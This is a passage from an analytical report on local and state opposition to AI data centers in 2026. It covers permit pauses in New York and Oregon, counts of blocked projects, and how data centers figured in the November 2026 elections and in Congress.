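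The Rockland County Business Journal predicted in July that Hochul would veto the bill because of her order. In September she announced further requirements for transparency, safety and incident reporting (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). The bill was still unsigned when she won another term in November, and the environmental coalition NY Renews urged her in *Gov Hochul* (2026) to sign it before the end of the year. Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2. That day, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) described the bill as still making its way to the governor's desk. A veto would leave the order in force.

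### A petition in rural Oregon

Amazon wants to build another hyperscale data center in Boardman, in rural eastern Oregon, where it already has more than a dozen across two counties. The new one needs a state air pollution permit, and residents sent regulators dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing. Seven hundred people signed a petition for one, according to the nonprofit Oregon Rural Action, which had also called for a three-year statewide moratorium.

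In July, Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, canceled plans for a data center in Salem (Webster, 2026, *Oregon governor sets broad-based pause on data centers*). On September 8, she stopped agencies from selling, leasing or otherwise providing state property for data centers until July 2027 (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). The pause had little immediate effect because, her office told The Corvallis Advocate, no agency was considering such a project (*In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data*, 2026).

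A month later, Kotek issued an order that applied to Boardman. In a letter dated October 9, she told the Department of Environmental Quality to stop issuing air and water pollution permits to new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most large data centers in Oregon, whether on public or private land, cannot be built without these permits, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek had repeatedly said she lacked the power to impose a statewide moratorium without the legislature, but halting the permits allowed her to impose most of one.

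The petitioners had asked for a hearing but got a delay, and their campaign was probably only one of several reasons for it. Kotek was responding to an update from the department on its permitting process, and she wrote that the pause would give her time to consider her advisory committee's recommendations before the 2027 legislative session. After nine months, the committee had produced 20 pages of preliminary findings and questions instead of the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to provide. Kotek was also running for reelection against a Republican who attacked her past support for data center tax breaks.

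Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said the state had acted "abruptly" and would lose thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of permanent jobs and billions of dollars in investment. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action thought the pause was not enough without new laws. Amazon still has the Boardman site, and the permit review can resume in July unless the legislature acts.

### Blocked and delayed projects after March

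In Data Center Watch's newest count, local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), down from at least 75 worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. The $68 billion includes projects that were only delayed, although the headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, describes the whole amount as blocked.

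This was a fall of 40% in the number of projects and nearly 50% in their value. The number of opposition groups barely changed, rising from 833 to 843. One quarter is too little to show that the movement has peaked, and more than twice as many projects were affected as in the same quarter of 2025. Opponents may also have lowered the count by discouraging developers from proposing projects in places likely to refuse them.

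The affected projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking during the quarter. The researchers are less likely to notice a project that nobody opposes, so the share among all proposed data centers may be lower.

Outright cancellations are rarer. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cited Heatmap Pro research showing that the 25 or more projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. The research firm BloombergNEF expected American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Comparing the two figures slightly understates the opponents' effect, since the first covers one year of cancellations and the second covers every data center running in 2035.

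Developers have begun suing to overturn local refusals of their projects and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

### Spending and construction

On May 11 the credit rating firm Moody's raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave to $785 billion, and it expected nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Lichtenberg described a blocked permit in rural Virginia as "a routing problem, not a stop sign" for these companies, because their customers had already committed the money. In September Uko reported that investment was still rising.

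Data center capacity and construction also grew. The real estate firm CBRE found that capacity in the main markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of it vacant and construction at a record (Vincent, 2026). In May, Deseret News reported that about 700 large data centers were under construction in the United States, compared with 3,000 in operation.

Both trends are continuing in Georgia. Almost 40 local governments in the state have approved some form of data center moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Yet CBRE found that the Atlanta area had overtaken Northern Virginia in data center construction. The moratoriums may have come partly in response to the boom, and they generally do not stop projects that already have permits.

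### Why blocked projects cannot be subtracted from spending

Data Center Watch's two counts for the first half of 2026 add up to $198 billion, about a quarter of Moody's spending forecast for the year. This doesn't mean opponents stopped a quarter of the building, because the counts include the full value of delayed projects. If a lawsuit delays a $10 billion, five-year campus by one year, the count includes the full $10 billion, but only about $2 billion less is spent in the current year, and all of it may be spent later. If the company spends the money in another county instead, national spending doesn't fall.

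The two totals also cover different things. Moody's figure includes chips and sites in other countries. An announced project value may cover buildings and power equipment but leave out the tenant's chips, which can be installed elsewhere if the project fails. Developers sometimes announce projects they may never be able to finance or connect to the grid, so opponents sometimes get credit for stopping data centers that would not have been built anyway.

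It is uncertain how many blocked projects move elsewhere. S&P Global quoted a warning that broad moratoriums lead developers and investors to choose places with more predictable rules. The developer Tract withdrew a proposed campus near Phoenix, then proposed a similar one in the same area. But moving gets harder as neighboring towns adopt their own pauses. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Each move also delays a project, which matters when almost no finished data center space is vacant.

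### Chips, power and the delay before pauses take effect

Shortages have probably limited construction more than opposition has so far. Lichtenberg reported that Moody's considered the semiconductor shortage a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, with data centers expected to use nearly half of the world's memory chips. CBRE found that local approvals had joined power and fiber-optic connections as constraints on new sites.

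Projects were running late before the moratoriums spread. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were delayed, according to the research firm Sightline (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could also be late, according to the headline of a July article (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be*, 2026). Local moratoriums can explain few of the 2025 delays, since the tracker listed only 28 local measures by the end of that year.

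The causes can also overlap. A town that refuses a transmission line leaves the data center it would have served short of power, and a developer waiting years for a grid connection gives opponents more time to organize. None of these figures shows how much of the lost time is due to each cause.

A shortage of chips or transformers should ease as manufacturers expand, but a county's ban lasts until it expires or officials repeal it. The permits that New York and Oregon withheld in 2026 were for data centers that would have opened perhaps in 2028 or later, so the record construction in the first half of 2026 is weak evidence of how much those pauses will matter. Both pauses could end in mid-2027. If other states let developers keep building until then, the national effect may be small, but developers would find it much harder to avoid a long halt in Texas by moving elsewhere.

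## Data centers in the 2026 elections and in Congress

Kaptur told Wright in April that a backlash was coming, though she didn't know what form it would take. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. Democrats took control of Congress the same day, after many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers. The local results are strong evidence of what people in those places thought of data centers, but the races for office are much weaker evidence because voters had plenty of other reasons to turn against Republicans.

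### Recalls and local ballot measures

Voters began removing officials over data centers well before Wright testified, starting with the 2023 recall in Cascade Locks, Oregon. By June 2026 a recall effort was also under way in Lowell, Michigan, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Data Centers Bi-Weekly Update* (2026). In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor, the vice mayor and another city commissioner because they had approved a Meta project a year earlier. Piqua voters also banned data centers from the city by two to one, as The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reported.

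Ohio held 21 of the 47 votes, in 18 communities. It already had 125 local moratoriums by election day, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer. Voters still overturned all four rezonings, with about 80% voting to do so, according to *Data Center Doldrums* by Lundry (2026), who built a website to track the local measures.

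Voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out their village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant, also by about 80%. In Trenton, a new ban on data centers blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project. According to Nissley (2026) in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, the ban also puts in doubt another facility that Prologis is already building.

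Lundry grouped the 47 measures by type. Support for restrictions was generally highest on questions about data centers themselves and lowest on questions about procedure.

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers locally (advisory votes) | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
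| A moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| A general procedure that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| A bond from large data centers seeking tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

The only defeat for restrictions was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The closest result was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where 53% voted to adopt zoning. Without zoning, the township would have had no control over a data center that a developer wanted to put at a former power plant. Some people who voted no may have disliked zoning itself, so the narrow margin is poor evidence that residents were more willing to accept the project because it was on an old industrial site.

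The median local vote for restrictions was about 77%, close to the national figure from exit polls by NBC and CBS, in which 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community. Towns that hold such votes might be expected to be more hostile than the rest of the country, because opponents there have usually already organized.

Nine of the Ohio communities passed versions of a constitutional amendment that the group Conserve Ohio wants to put on the statewide ballot in 2027. The amendment would ban any data center that draws more than 25 megawatts. In June, state lawmakers had postponed their own data center rules until after the election, mainly because they disagreed about cutting tax breaks. After the vote, Conserve Ohio urged supporters to press lawmakers for a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year.

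### Sherrod Brown's campaign against Jon Husted

Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024 and ran in 2026 for the last two years of the term that JD Vance gave up to become vice president. His opponent was Senator Jon Husted, a former lieutenant governor whom Ohio's Republican governor appointed to the seat in January 2025. *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026) reports that candidates had paid hardly any attention to data centers the year before.

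Brown's ads blamed Husted personally, calling him the "face of data centers in Ohio". In one, Brown said that one of the world's largest data centers was going up in Wood County, in northwest Ohio, because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. The figure is a campaign claim and presumably refers to tax breaks, which Husted could promote as lieutenant governor but couldn't grant alone. The ad tied the data center to a complaint about favors for the rich, which could appeal to voters far from Wood County. Brown also called for a moratorium, according to *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026).

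By September, debate over a giant project on federal land in southeastern Ohio dominated the state's Senate race, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). The description fits the Portsmouth campus, which Wright had cited to Kaptur as a good use of old industrial land. If it is the same project, one he hoped would calm the opposition became a campaign issue within five months.

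On August 18 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, warned in a memo that Husted could lose his seat because of data centers. The committee wrote that Brown was using the issue "because it works" and that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026) quoted the memo two days later in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, an article about Trump's praise for the jobs and taxes that data centers bring.

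The memo is good evidence that Republican strategists were worried, but the committee may have had a reason to overstate the danger. The committee added that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". This seems partly intended as an appeal to technology companies, which the party was already urging to repair data centers' reputation.

The committee also suggested that voters might choose a Republican over a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction if the Republican would allow data centers only where local voters approved them and the companies paid for their own power and water. November's results suggest that this compromise would still have stopped many projects. Voters rejected data centers in all 13 local measures where a yes vote meant allowing one.

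Husted also sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate, where it did not pass, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The bill would only have required states to consider a new standard. Gabe Evans of Colorado, the main Republican sponsor of the version that the House approved 417–3, lost his seat as well.

Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio's Senate race. He led 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN called the race with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Lundry put the margin at about five points after more votes were counted. Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024. Amy Acton, also a Democrat, won the governor's race.

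Kaptur won too, in a rematch with Derek Merrin, a Republican former state representative whom she had narrowly beaten in 2024. She will begin her 23rd term in January, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Marcy Kaptur wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026). She won even though Ohio had redrawn the district in October 2025 to lean more Republican, according to CBS News' *Democratic Rep. Marcy Kaptur wins rematch in Ohio's 9th District* (2026). But she has held the seat for more than four decades and ran in a very good year for Democrats, so her win can't be credited to data centers either.

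### Whether data centers decided the Ohio race

Trump's unpopularity is enough to explain Husted's defeat. In *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,090 likely voters from October 26 to 29, 54% disapproved of Trump's performance and 45% approved, a nine-point gap that is wider than Brown's winning margin. Nearly half also called the economy poor. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the election that Trump's falling popularity was the biggest factor. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credited Brown's focus on affordability.

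Even so, a minor issue can decide a close race. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a five-point win disappears if 2.5% of voters switch from the winner to the loser. Data centers could have moved that many voters in Ohio even if most voters ranked other issues much higher.

Exit polls can't show whether data centers affected the election results, partly because voters' answers depend so much on the question. In NBC's national exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were at least a major factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress, but only 23% called them crucial. About 90% called government corruption or the cost of living a crucial or major factor. A national survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, asked 1,952 registered voters to name their single most important issue. Three percent chose data centers, which ranked 14th of 15 issues.

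OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but TrueDot's survey also included a useful experiment, which split the sample in half at random. TrueDot asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. People seem more willing to say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes that it did.

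A voter can also call data centers a major factor without having changed sides because of them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and that the opposition therefore benefited Democratic candidates. The second point doesn't follow from the first, because 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in CBS's exit poll were opposed. In an electorate divided equally between the two parties, about 58% of opponents would be Democrats even if the issue had changed no votes. CBS News also found that Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted mainly for Republicans.

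Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). That much spending suggests strategists expected voters to care about the subject. But Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

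Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, suggested that Democrats found it hard to stand out because so many Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats may instead have run these ads mostly in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway. The magazine also argued that anger about data centers adds to a wider anger about prices. If so, some voters who named the cost of living were partly thinking of data centers, and polls that list the two separately understate the influence of data centers.

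Comparing Brown's results in 2024 and 2026 would give better evidence, since he ran statewide both times. If his share of the vote rose by four points across Ohio but by eight in townships with a disputed project, the extra four points would suggest that data centers helped him. Those townships would have to be compared with places that have similar incomes, power prices and voting histories, because developers choose cheap rural land, and such areas may have turned against Trump for other reasons. County returns are not detailed enough when a dispute involves only one township.

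Even with precinct returns, researchers could not detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as that of statewide ads on people worried about their bills. To measure it, they would need to interview the same voters before and after they saw the ads, or show the ads to a randomly chosen group and compare its votes with everyone else's.

### Candidates who changed position

Candidates who campaigned in favor of data centers and won competitive races are hard to find. The closest example is David Crowley, the Democrat elected governor of Wisconsin, who had said the state could become an "AI and data hub" for the world. His Republican opponent, Rep. Tom Tiffany, ran an ad calling him "Data Center David Crowley", although Tiffany had described data centers as "exciting new technology" in January and had voted to speed up their construction. Neither man supported a moratorium in August,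 but Crowley later backed one, along with an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, also changed course. In November 2025 he had celebrated a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". After his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, attacked him, he promised to end a tax exemption and delay projects while the state reviewed their energy use. Trump called the shift "a mistake". Abbott lost to Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new data center approvals. Crowley and Abbott both moved toward restrictions, but only Crowley, the Democrat, won. That fits a national swing against Trump's party better than a vote about data centers.

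Their reversals show how few politicians wanted to defend the industry by the fall. ABC News reported that the Associated Press had called 34 governors' races, and Data Center Watch found that 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation and 12 of them backed bans or moratoriums. But when nearly all candidates take the same position, their wins are weak evidence that it helped elect them.

Newsweek rated members of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster to compare winners with losers. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election, 13 were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Members in closely divided districts were also the most likely to lose in a bad year for their party, whatever they thought of AI.

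### The Energy-Water bill and a national pause

Congress had argued about data centers long before the election but settled little. On May 20 the House Appropriations Committee took up the fiscal year 2027 bill to fund Wright's department. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators add data center language to Energy-Water bill* that House Democrats offered amendments to draw attention to data centers' energy and water use, and that the committee added language on data centers to the bill.

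The committee approved the Republican-written $58.5 billion bill 34–25. Democrats opposed it and pressed for a bipartisan version. The bill would also strengthen the department's AI work, so even the Democrats' most visible effort that spring left government support for AI in place. Congress can use a spending bill to direct a department's money and request information from it, but such a bill is an awkward way to regulate thousands of private data centers.

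Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, went much further. Their legislation would halt construction of new large AI data centers until stricter federal rules are in place. It began in the Senate, and a House version followed in June. The Joyce Foundation, which funds environmental work in the Great Lakes region, considered it unlikely to pass soon.

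The midterms improved those chances, but not by enough. Slade and colleagues, writing for More Perfect Union, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had run on a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They did not say how many supporters of a moratorium lost. Even if all 47 were in the House, they would be far short of the 218 votes needed for a majority. Trump could also veto a pause, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

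Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* on November 18 that Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, "remains firmly opposed" to a pause, even as the idea was gaining support. His committee had unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in July, so his opposition to a pause doesn't mean he wants data centers left alone. Many Republicans will likewise vote to shield customers from costs but don't want Washington to stop construction.

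On Newsweek's five-point scale, where 5 is the most favorable to the industry, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four AI subjects it rated, including safety and jobs. Both parties are also divided internally over data centers. Trump praised them, while the Republicans' Senate committee warned that the party could lose a seat over them. Democrats disagree about whether to stop construction or set conditions for it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want a national halt, while Aaron Ford, a Democrat running for governor of Nevada, proposed to halt new tax breaks, audit existing projects and help local governments negotiate better terms.

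Industry leaders seemed to expect new rules. Two days after the election, OpenAI announced new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers at every level for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the Associated Press that the industry should expect winning candidates who had promised moratoriums to try to deliver them.

At the start of December, Congress had not passed a national pause, and the permitting bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades was still pending in the House. Bills that don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce their pause bill. Democrats will then control the committees, and Guthrie will lose his chairmanship. Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the energy and water subcommittee, will be in line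 to lead it and could preside over the energy secretary's next budget hearing.
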